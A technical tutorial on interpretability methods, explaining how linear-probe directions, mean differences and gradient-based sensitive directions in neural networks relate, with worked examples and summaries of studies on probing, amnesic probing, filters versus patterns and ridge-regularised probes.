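# Comparing the directions probes find with the directions a model is sensitive to

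## What is being compared, and why probe accuracy is not enough

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries for every word or word-piece. One question in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, is whether these numbers contain information about a given concept, such as the tense of a sentence, the truth of a statement, or the presence of a horse in a photograph. Researchers usually test this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the numbers, while keeping the network fixed.

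A successful probe finds a direction in a model's activation space. Other methods find directions along which changing the activations alters the model's output. The two kinds of direction should lie close together if the output depends on the concept in the form the probe reads, but often they don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranked a language model's internal features by their alignment with a truth probe and by their influence on the model's True/False answer. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

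### The basic operations

A network's activation at a given layer and position is the vector of numbers it holds there while processing an input. In a layer that holds only two numbers, an input might give the activation h = (3, 1). A direction is a vector of length one in the same space, such as u = (0.6, 0.8). A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it. For example, in a space with three coordinates, the first two axes span a plane of rank 2.

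The projection of h onto u measures how much of the activation lies along that direction. We compute it by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

A linear probe computes the same sum with its own weights w, adds an offset b, and predicts that the concept is present when the result, w·h + b, is above zero. Training sets the weights to fit labelled examples. With w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the probe returns 9 + 4 − 10 = 3, so it predicts "present". Dividing w by its length, 5, gives the probe direction, which here is u again.

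Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction. Subtracting 2.6 × u from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection onto u is zero. After ablation along u, the probe returns −10 for every input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the network runs. Adding 2u to h gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6.

The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate. If the rest of the network computes y = 2h₁ − h₂, the gradient is (2, −1), and the slope along u is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Steering by 2u raises y by 0.8, from 5 to 5.8. A sensitive direction is one along which changing the activation changes the output. Sensitivity varies in degree, so moving along u has some effect on y, but moving the same distance along the gradient has the largest effect. In a real network, the gradient also varies from input to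 input because the later layers are nonlinear.

### Four claims that people run together

The sentence "the model represents tense" may mean any of the following.

- A probe can decode the concept from the activations.
- The probe's direction overlaps with the sensitive directions.
- Changing the activation along the probe's direction changes the output.
- The network uses the concept in its ordinary computation, on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

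*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between decoding and intervening with refusal, a chatbot's declining to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that they affect refusal on the prompts tested, but not that they are *the* refusal mechanism. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale of six levels, from "some decoder does better than a guess that ignores the activation" up to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

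Overlap and effect are more closely related than the others. If a direction overlaps with the gradient at a single input, the output has a nonzero slope along that direction, so a small enough step must change the output. Overlap no longer guarantees an effect when we average gradients over many inputs or take large steps.

### A perfect probe on a coordinate that does nothing

In a simple two-coordinate network, a concept can be perfectly decodable while the other three claims about it are false. Each input has two independent yes/no properties, z and s, each coded as +1 or −1. The layer holds h = (z, s), and the output is y = 3h₂, where a positive value means "yes". A probe for the concept z with weights (1, 0) has 100% accuracy. The gradient of y with respect to h is (0, 3), which is at a right angle to the probe direction, so the overlap is zero. Ablating the first coordinate leaves y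 unchanged for all four kinds of input, and so does steering along it by any amount.

If z and s instead always agree in the probe's training data, the only activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and many mixtures of them all separate the two classes without error. A probe that puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes finds the direction (0.71, 0.71). This direction has a large overlap with the sensitive direction (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.71, and ablating it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and moves the output from 3 to 0, even though y does not depend on z. Only an input on which z and s disagree would expose the confusion between them. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives a practical example in which a probe for the position of the target object may return the position of a red mug if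 the mug was the only target in its training data.

Steering can also change the output through a coordinate that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. If the output were y = 3h₂ + 4 × max(0, h₁ − 5), the second term would be zero on ordinary inputs, where h₁ is 1 or −1, and the network would behave exactly as before. Steering the first coordinate by +10 would move it to 9 or 11 and add 16 or 24 to the output, far more than the first term contributes, through a term that no ordinary input activates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says that ablation suggests a feature is necessary on some distribution of inputs and steering suggests it is sufficient in some context, but warns that either can produce activations outside the range the network normally meets.

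A linear probe's failure also proves little, because later layers may use information that the probe decodes poorly. Shi and colleagues analyze a layer with a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, that stores two features, each either 0 or 1 and rarely active. A later layer can almost always recover f₁ by keeping only the positive part of h, and f₂ by keeping only the positive part of −h. But the best linear prediction of either feature explains only half its variance, however rare the features are. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar result in trained image models that count objects. Activations at the objects' positions in the middle layers influenced the predicted count, although a probe decoded the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a probe decoded the count accurately from the same positions, but the activations there had no influence on the prediction.

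### How the doubt about probes arose

Probing spread through language research in the second half of the 2010s, and many researchers took a high probe score as a sign of what the model had learned or relied on. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, argues that this inference is weak because the probe is trained after the model is finished, and nothing in the probe's training refers to the model's own task.

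The earliest relevant experiment, in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), tested probes rather than the model they were applied to. The model was ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech, and also set a control task in which every word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of 45 tags and the probe had to predict that tag. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only succeed by memorising which word got which. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the other probe's was 4.5, although they had nearly the same accuracy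 on parts of speech. ELMo's layers also ranked differently on the two measures, as the first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4).

Control tasks are a good reason to prefer linear probes, but they don't show whether ELMo itself relies on parts of speech. Belinkov also notes that it is unclear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences.

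In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. A probe then predicted tense from the sentence vectors of both. For one typical architecture, the probe's accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense-only training, against 50% for guessing. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

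Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the tense scores fell to between 61% and 64%, but they still did not depend on whether tense had varied in training. In a further test, networks compared the first letters of artificial strings, half of which contained the letter *c* at random. Probes still detected the *c* well above chance, though less well in narrower networks. These probes had a hidden layer, which could raise Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorising, but Ravichander and colleagues guarded against this by using different words to signal the property in training and test. The experiment does not show how the finished networks behave. A network trained on a task that gives no reason to use tense can still change its output when the tense changes, and testing for this requires an intervention.

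### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did so with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property from BERT's activations, then removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step and counted how many words it predicted correctly.

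The experiment had two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to account for the damage that removing any directions would do. The other gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the last step, to test whether the missing property explained the drop in performance. The results below are for the final layer with the word visible to BERT, a setting in which BERT normally scores 94%.

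| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Correct words after removal (%) | Correct words after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

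Of the six properties, probes decoded the dependency label (a word's grammatical role) least accurately, yet removing it did the most damage. Removing phrase boundaries did no damage, though probes decoded them with 83% to 85% accuracy. Across all six, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was below 0.1 in magnitude (p = 0.871).

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With six data points, only a value near 0.9 would have been significant, and the number of directions removed varied widely, in one case reaching 738 of the 768 in BERT's activations. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence because so few directions were removed, but it comes from only one place in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier, and when they hid the word and removed the information from middle layers, prediction got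 somewhat worse.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) later repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. For two of them, dependency labels and fine parts of speech, random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They then tried a lighter method that removes one direction per label, computed from average activations. For dependency labels, this removed 41 directions and reduced the probe's accuracy to 14%, close to the 11% achieved by always guessing the same label. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 94% after removing 41 random directions. So BERT's predictions do depend on what was removed, but the loss is about 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. They did not retest phrase boundaries.

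### A probe may miss its own concept

All of this assumes that the probe has captured the concept in its label. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested that assumption in *Probing the Probes*, using ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For each kind, such as horses, they trained an ordinary probe and collected the images without a horse that it wrongly labelled as horses. They then trained a second probe, using no images of horses, to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses. When tested on detecting the actual objects, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

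Much of the ordinary probe's success must therefore come from what accompanies the object, such as pasture for horses or roads for cars. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, accuracy dropped from 0.83 to 0.55, with chance at 0.5. Some of that drop may occur because pasted images look odd, since even probes trained on the object's outline reached only 0.59. Still, a direction that partly represents pasture is a poor basis for comparison. It may overlap with a sensitive direction because the classifier's output depends on pasture, just as the careless probe in the toy network overlapped through s.

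### The order of work

A sound comparison starts with a probe fitted on data where the concept varies independently of the features it usually occurs with, and tested on examples where the concept and those features don't occur together. The directions the model is sensitive to must then be found from its output, without reference to the probe, using gradients or interventions such as Distributed Alignment Search, which trains a subspace to have a predicted effect on the output. The last step is to measure the overlap between the two sets of directions and compare it with the overlap expected from the same number of random directions.

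Then one repeats the whole procedure with new random seeds and new data samples, because a low overlap between the two kinds of direction means little if two runs of the same method overlap no more than that. Next, one ablates and steers along both kinds of direction, using random directions as a control. Finally, one states the claim, which should go no further than the completed steps support.

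## Choosing and fitting the probe direction

The probe direction for a concept depends on how the probe is fitted. Two linear probes trained on the same activations and labels can have nearly perpendicular directions simply because one was trained with a penalty on large weights and the other wasn't. Anyone who compares a probe direction with a direction the model is sensitive to therefore has to say how they fitted the probe. The common methods are closely related, and most of them differ only in the value of one parameter.

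### From least squares to the mean difference

The formulas use two quantities. The mean difference, Δμ, is the average activation when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each coordinate varies across inputs (on its diagonal) and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together (off the diagonal).

Least squares finds the weights w and offset b that minimise the sum of (w·h + b − y)² over the n training examples, where the label y is +1 or −1. Subtracting the means from h and y first removes b. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero then gives Σw = c, where c contains the covariance of each coordinate of h with y. If the two classes are the same size, c is half of Δμ, so the least-squares direction is that of Σ⁻¹Δμ.

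Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w to the total squared error. The same steps then give w = (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty has the same effect as adding λ/n to the variance of every coordinate.

The Fisher discriminant instead maximises (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w), the squared gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the variance of the scores within a class. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, which measures how examples with the same label differ from one another. Rescaling w doesn't change the ratio, so we can hold the gap fixed and minimise the variance, which gives Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. This is the same direction that least squares gives. For balanced classes, Σ equals Σ_W + ¼ΔμΔμᵀ, and multiplying any w by the second term gives a multiple of Δμ. So if Σw points along Δμ, Σ_W w does too.

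Adding λI to either covariance gives a family of directions, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. Setting λ = 0 gives the Fisher discriminant. As λ grows, λI dominates the covariance and the direction turns toward the mean difference, Δμ. Ridge probes give the same family of directions, with λ/n in place of λ.

The directions at the two ends of the path can be far apart. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that they coincide only if Δμ is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance, so that multiplying by the matrix stretches Δμ without turning it. Otherwise the cosine between them is at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest within-class variance along any direction divided by the smallest. Because κ is usually enormous in a language model, this bound guarantees very little. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*,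 computed the family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. At the probe end, the cosine with the mean difference was between 0.25 and 0.46, an angle of 63° to 76°.

Most researchers fit probes by logistic regression, which models the probability of the concept as a smooth function of w·h + b and picks the weights that make the observed labels most likely. These weights have no closed formula. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the Fisher direction given unlimited data, but it may not with limited data. When some direction separates the training examples perfectly, the likelihood keeps improving as the weights grow. With a penalty on large weights, the fitted direction approaches the one that puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes as the penalty shrinks to zero, and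 that direction depends on the few examples nearest the boundary.

The closed formulas also fail when there are fewer examples than coordinates, because the estimated covariance has no inverse and least squares has no unique solution. Sadeghi and Becker show that in this case, as λ approaches zero, the family tends to the part of Δμ along which no training example deviates from its class average. Along this direction, every training example in a class gets the same score, so the probe separates its training data perfectly, and it would generally do so even if the labels were random.

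### Filters and patterns

The difference between the two ends of the family is an old problem in brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two electrodes, one of which records a brain signal plus the heartbeat while the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first best recovers the brain signal, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). A surgeon who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would look for the signal at both electrodes, although the second doesn't pick it up.

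Haufe and colleagues call a decoder's weights a filter, because they both amplify the signal and cancel noise. A pattern instead shows how strongly the signal appears in each coordinate. Regressing each coordinate of h on the score w·h gives the filter's pattern. The slopes are proportional to the covariance between h and the score, which is Σw. For a least-squares or Fisher probe, w points along Σ⁻¹Δμ, so the pattern points along the mean difference Δμ.

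Suppose a layer has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and the difference between the class means is Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Multiplying Δμ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix gives the filter (5.26, −4.74), which is proportional to (1, −0.9). The filter is 42° from Δμ and puts nearly as much weight on h₂ as on h₁, although the mean of h₂ is the same in both classes. h₂ is useful because its noise is correlated with the noise in h₁. Subtracting 0.9 times h₂ from h₁ leaves the gap between the class means at 1 but cuts the variance within each class from 1 to 0.19. Multiplying (1, −0.9) by the covariance matrix gives (0.19, 0), which points in the same direction as Δμ.

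The table follows the family from one end to the other, with accuracy calculated for Gaussian classes of equal size.

| λ | Direction (before normalising) | Angle to Δμ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 42.0° | 87.4 |
| 0.1 | (1, −0.82) | 39.3° | 87.0 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24.2° | 78.8 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 4.7° | 70.5 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 69.1 |

Suppose the later layers compute y = h₂. The gradient is (0, 1), and its cosine with the normalised filter is −0.67, a substantial overlap. But the average of h₂ is the same in both classes, so the presence of the concept doesn't change the average output. If the later layers compute y = 0.9h₁ + h₂ instead, the gradient is perpendicular to the filter, yet y is 0.9 higher on average when the concept is present. In both cases, overlap with the filter is misleading, while overlap with Δμ correctly shows whether the average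 output changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear readout is insensitive to the concept exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to the pattern, provided the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the pattern.

A gradient can still be closer to the filter than to the mean difference, because a gradient is also a set of weights. If the later layers have learned to detect the concept as accurately as possible, they also subtract the noise. Their gradient is then proportional to (1, −0.9), with a cosine of 1 to the filter and 0.74 to the mean difference. Overlap with the mean difference therefore shows whether the output shifts when the concept is present, while overlap with the filter shows whether the model decodes the concept as the best linear decoder would.

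Haufe and colleagues tested how well filters and patterns recover a known signal in 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor that partly overlapped with it made up 60%, and the rest was noise. The patterns correlated with the true signal at 0.96 to 0.99. The filters correlated with it at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights, and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. The filters matched the signal less well than the patterns even though cross-validation had chosen the best penalties for prediction, and Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularisation does not make a decoder's weights interpretable.

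*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) later applied the distinction to deep networks and pointed out that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the term "suppressor variables" for coordinates that help a decoder only by cancelling noise, and confirms that the pattern of an unregularised discriminant removes them completely.

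One weakness of a pattern is that it includes everything that varies with the concept, such as the pasture in photographs of horses. Another is that converting a filter to a pattern adds little information. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the probe's weights only through its predictions, so two probes with identical predictions have identical patterns. For least squares, one can compute the pattern without fitting a probe, using the covariance of each coordinate with the label.

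### Concept vectors in vision models

In computer vision, researchers use the probe direction as a concept activation vector, which represents a concept such as "striped" inside an image classifier. They usually take it from the weights of a linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared these weights with mean differences, using concepts they could insert or remove. They stamped dates onto some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and swapped body parts on computer-generated birds.

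Pahde and colleagues inserted a concept into images and took the resulting shift in activations as the true concept direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, and on all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the filter was. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the activations before training brought the filter closer to the true direction, but not as close as the mean difference.

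This comparison favours the mean difference by construction, since the true direction is a difference between activations with and without the concept. Two further experiments are more informative because they involve the model's output. One used TCAV, a test that multiplies the gradient of a class score by the concept vector and reports the fraction of results that are positive. A score of 0.5 indicates no influence. The birds were designed so that one body part determined each class, so a correct test should give a score far from 0.5. Mean differences gave a score as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while filters did so in ResNet18 but not in VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. The other experiment was a two-dimensional example in which the classifier ignored the concept. The mean difference correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, while the filter gave one that changed with the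 angle of the noise.

The other experiment retrained classifiers with a penalty on their sensitivity along the concept vector, to stop them from relying on the stamped dates. For ResNet18, accuracy on lesion images that all carried a date was 54% before correction, at most 60% after correction with a filter, and 73% with the mean difference. But correction with the mean difference also removed something the classifier needed, since accuracy on images without dates dropped from 84% to 76%, compared with 82% to 84% after correction with filters. On brightened X-rays, ResNet18 did better with some filters than with the mean difference.

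Fel and colleagues found a larger gap with a similar penalty on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background predicts the species in training. Their family of directions also runs from the Fisher direction through the mean difference, but continues to the direction of greatest variance. When they penalised reliance on the background along the Fisher direction, accuracy on the worst-affected group of images was 61% to 63%, compared with more than 94% along the mean difference. Directions somewhat beyond the mean difference did about equally well, but performance fell closer to the direction of greatest variance. The unregularised probe therefore lies outside a broad range of directions that work well for this purpose.

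### Why unregularised probes favour quiet directions

In the two-coordinate example, the filter rotates away from Δμ for a good reason, because the second coordinate really does help to cancel noise. In a layer with thousands of coordinates, a probe can also rotate for a bad reason. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why with the principal components of the activations. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by variance, along which the activations are uncorrelated with each other. Because of this, the ridge problem splits into a separate problem for each component, and the solution is

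weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n).

Without a penalty, a component with very little variance gets a large weight unless its covariance with the target is even smaller. In a finite sample, the covariance is usually not that small. Even a component unrelated to the target typically has a sample covariance of about σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero.

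For example, suppose a probe is fitted to 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. An irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 10 typically gets a weight of 0.001, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of 1.1. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 adds 1.25 to both variances. The weight on the high-variance component hardly changes, while the weight on the low-variance one drops to about 0.0001.

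As λ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the target, so a high-variance component unrelated to the target still gets almost no weight.

Emneby and colleagues tested the argument on two networks. One was a small transformer that predicts the next symbol in sequences generated by a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each state, and the probe had to read those probabilities from the activations. Because the three probabilities sum to one, they have two degrees of freedom and correspond to a plane rather than a single direction. The other network was the language model Llama-2-7B, given prompts about 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The probe had to read each person's birth year from layer 8.

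For both networks, they compared the directions found by least squares and ridge with those found by Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which trains directions using interventions. They then tested every direction by intervention. In the small transformer, they moved the activation within the probe's plane to represent new probabilities and checked whether the predicted symbols changed accordingly. In Llama-2-7B, they replaced one person's component along the direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the second person's. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

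| Network | Method | Error in reading the target | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
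| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probes predicted the targets most accurately, but they were almost at a right angle to DAS, and intervening along them had almost no effect. On Llama-2-7B, their intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes were less accurate but came within 30° of DAS and worked nearly as well in interventions. They were also not just following variance, since the ridge direction in Llama-2-7B largely excludes the highest-variance component, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction.

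A component that has no effect on its own might still matter in combination with others, so Emneby and colleagues also used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama-2-7B. They found no direction that changed the output. But those components held only about 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the search left out most of that weight.

To choose the ridge penalty, Emneby and colleagues fitted probes with about a dozen penalties, ran the interventions with each probe, and kept the one with the lowest error after intervention. If they had chosen by accuracy on the training data, they would always have ended up with no penalty.

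Accuracy on held-out data is a better guide, but not a reliable one. On Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on the data used to fit it to 0.38 on held-out data, while the ridge probe's error only rose from 0.27 to 0.28, so checking held-out accuracy would have identified the bad probe. On the small transformer, however, the least-squares probe had the lower held-out error (0.0004, compared with 0.005 for ridge), even though it had no effect in interventions.

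Sampling noise can't explain that result, because the main analysis of the small transformer used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues don't explain why this component covaries with the target at all. Their formula implies only that least squares will inflate whatever covariance the component has.

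Selecting the penalty by intervention also weakens the comparison with DAS, because both methods then depend on intervention results and the main experiments had no separate test set. Emneby and colleagues reply that selection can only choose among directions fitted to decode the target, and one of these was still close to the DAS direction. Their reply is fair, since in 4,096 dimensions the best of a dozen unrelated directions would not come anywhere near 26° from DAS. On Llama-2-7B, the angle to DAS also fell steadily as the penalty grew, then rose again once the penalty was too large, though on the small transformer it did not rise again.

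The theory predicts that least squares will find the wrong directions, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge will find the ones the network uses. The evidence for ridge comes from two experiments, only one of them with a large language model. Even in that experiment, the ridge intervention gave only partial control, reducing the typical error in the predicted decade from 3.7 decades to 2.7 (after taking square roots). The theory is also about regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers.

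### Practical choices

The effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations, so Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of the average within-class variance per coordinate. This average was about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a penalty of 1 would be heavy in LLaMA and negligible in Gemma. In all three of their models, accuracy on held-out examples peaked when λ was roughly 0.3 to 3 times the average, while steering worked best at other values of λ. Ridge regression penalties should be compared using λ/n, since doubling the data at a fixed λ halves the effective penalty.

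It is safest to fit the probe over a wide range of penalties and report its overlap with the sensitive direction for each. If only one probe is reported, held-out accuracy is the right criterion for testing whether the best decoder overlaps with what the model uses, because it keeps the choice of probe independent of the interventions. Choosing the penalty by intervention effect is reasonable when the aim is to find a direction that changes the model's behavior, but the final overlap and effect should then be measured on inputs that were not used to choose the penalty.

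Having more examples than coordinates makes the least-squares solution unique, but the probe can still overfit. In the Llama-2-7B experiment, the unpenalised probe overfitted badly with nearly twice as many examples as coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, a penalty is essential. The mean difference can still be used because it requires no matrix inverse, but its sampling error grows as the number of examples falls.

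Centring the activations, or fitting an offset, should be routine. Otherwise the weights have to compensate for the average activation, which can be large and has nothing to do with the concept. The averages used for centring should be computed from the training data alone, then subtracted from both the training and test data.

Scaling needs more care because it affects mean differences and probe weights in opposite ways. Pahde and colleagues show that multiplying one coordinate by 10 multiplies that entry of the mean difference by 10 but divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic probe by 10. Gradients and interventions normally refer to the original activations, so the probe direction must be converted back to those units before any comparison. If each coordinate was standardised, this means dividing a probe's weights by the standard deviations but multiplying a mean difference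 by them. Standardising also changes the effect of a ridge penalty, because all coordinates then have the same variance.

Whitening goes further and rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that the least-squares probe and the mean difference then give the same direction if the classes are balanced. The two directions differ again when converted back to the model's original coordinates, so their agreement after whitening is not evidence that they agree in those coordinates.

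If the claim is only that a probe can detect the concept, the filter is enough. Ablation, steering and comparisons with gradients also need the pattern. In the two-coordinate example, ablating along the filter disables that probe but leaves a gap of 0.67 between the class averages, so a new probe could still reach about 60% accuracy. Ablating along the mean difference removes the gap and leaves nothing a linear probe could use.

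It is best to compute the pattern directly from the class averages, because the formula Σw recovers the mean difference from an unpenalised least-squares probe but not from a heavily penalised one. With a very large penalty, the probe in the example already points along the mean difference, (1, 0). Multiplying it by the covariance of all the activations gives (1.25, 0.9), which is 36° away from the mean difference, on the opposite side from the filter.

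The same distinction applies to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a large learned dictionary. Fel and colleagues note that the encoder weights that detect a feature act as a filter, while the decoder vector that writes the feature back into the activation acts as a pattern. A probe's weights are therefore best compared with the encoder weights, and a mean difference with the decoder vector.

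## Finding sensitive directions from gradients and attribution

A direction can matter for one output and not for another, so the search for sensitive directions starts with choosing an output, which has to be a single number. For a language model, this is usually a logit margin, the difference between the logits of two tokens. A logit is the score the model gives a token (a word or word-piece) before it turns the scores into probabilities. For example, the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False" is positive when the model favours "True" over "False". Backpropagation computes the gradient g of this margin with respect to the activation at a chosen layer and position, using one forward and one backward run per input. The slope of the margin along any direction u is then g·u.

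The margin has to track the concept rather than the layout of the question. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected". The models were steered along mean differences, and the same directions were used again after the letters were reassigned. With the original letters, steering raised the margin of the intended answer by 4.63. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the same steering still raised the margin of the original letter by 3.00, but lowered the margin of the intended answer by 0.33.

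Gao and colleagues also computed the gradients of the margins between letters. The part of the steering directions inside the main gradient subspace made up 15.4% of their squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter-following effect. The gradient of "C minus A" therefore finds directions that favour a letter, and finding those that favour "expected" requires averaging over prompts that use different letters for it.

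Some outputs can't be differentiated, such as the path of a robot arm in a physics simulator. One can still estimate sensitivity by taking a small step forwards and backwards along each direction and dividing the change in output by the distance between the two points. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did this along 32 directions in a robot-control model. It also found a working steering direction without the simulator, by backpropagating a probe's weights through the layers that produce the robot's actions. A probe can thus help find a sensitive direction if the chain of derivatives includes the model's later layers.

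### Mean gradients and gradient covariance

There are two common ways to combine the gradients from different inputs. One is to take the mean gradient, E[g]. The other is to compute the matrix E[ggᵀ], whose entries are the average products of pairs of gradient coordinates, and take its top eigenvectors. For a unit vector u,

uᵀE[ggᵀ]u = E[(g·u)²] = (mean slope along u)² + variance of the slope along u.

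The top eigenvector of E[ggᵀ] is therefore the direction with the largest mean squared slope. Researchers call this matrix the gradient covariance, although they don't subtract the mean gradient. *Learning Active Subspaces for Effective and Scalable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) applies the same construction to a network's parameters and calls the span of the top eigenvectors the active subspace.

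A direction the model is sensitive to can be absent from the mean gradient but show up in the gradients' covariance. Suppose y = h₁h₂, where h₁ is +1 if the model is told to answer honestly and −1 if it is told to lie, and h₂ measures how true a statement looks. The gradient is (h₂, h₁). At the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it is (0, 1) and (0, −1). The mean gradient is zero because y increases with h₂ at the first input and decreases with h₂ at the second. The covariance E[ggᵀ] has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is (0, 1), the h₂ direction.

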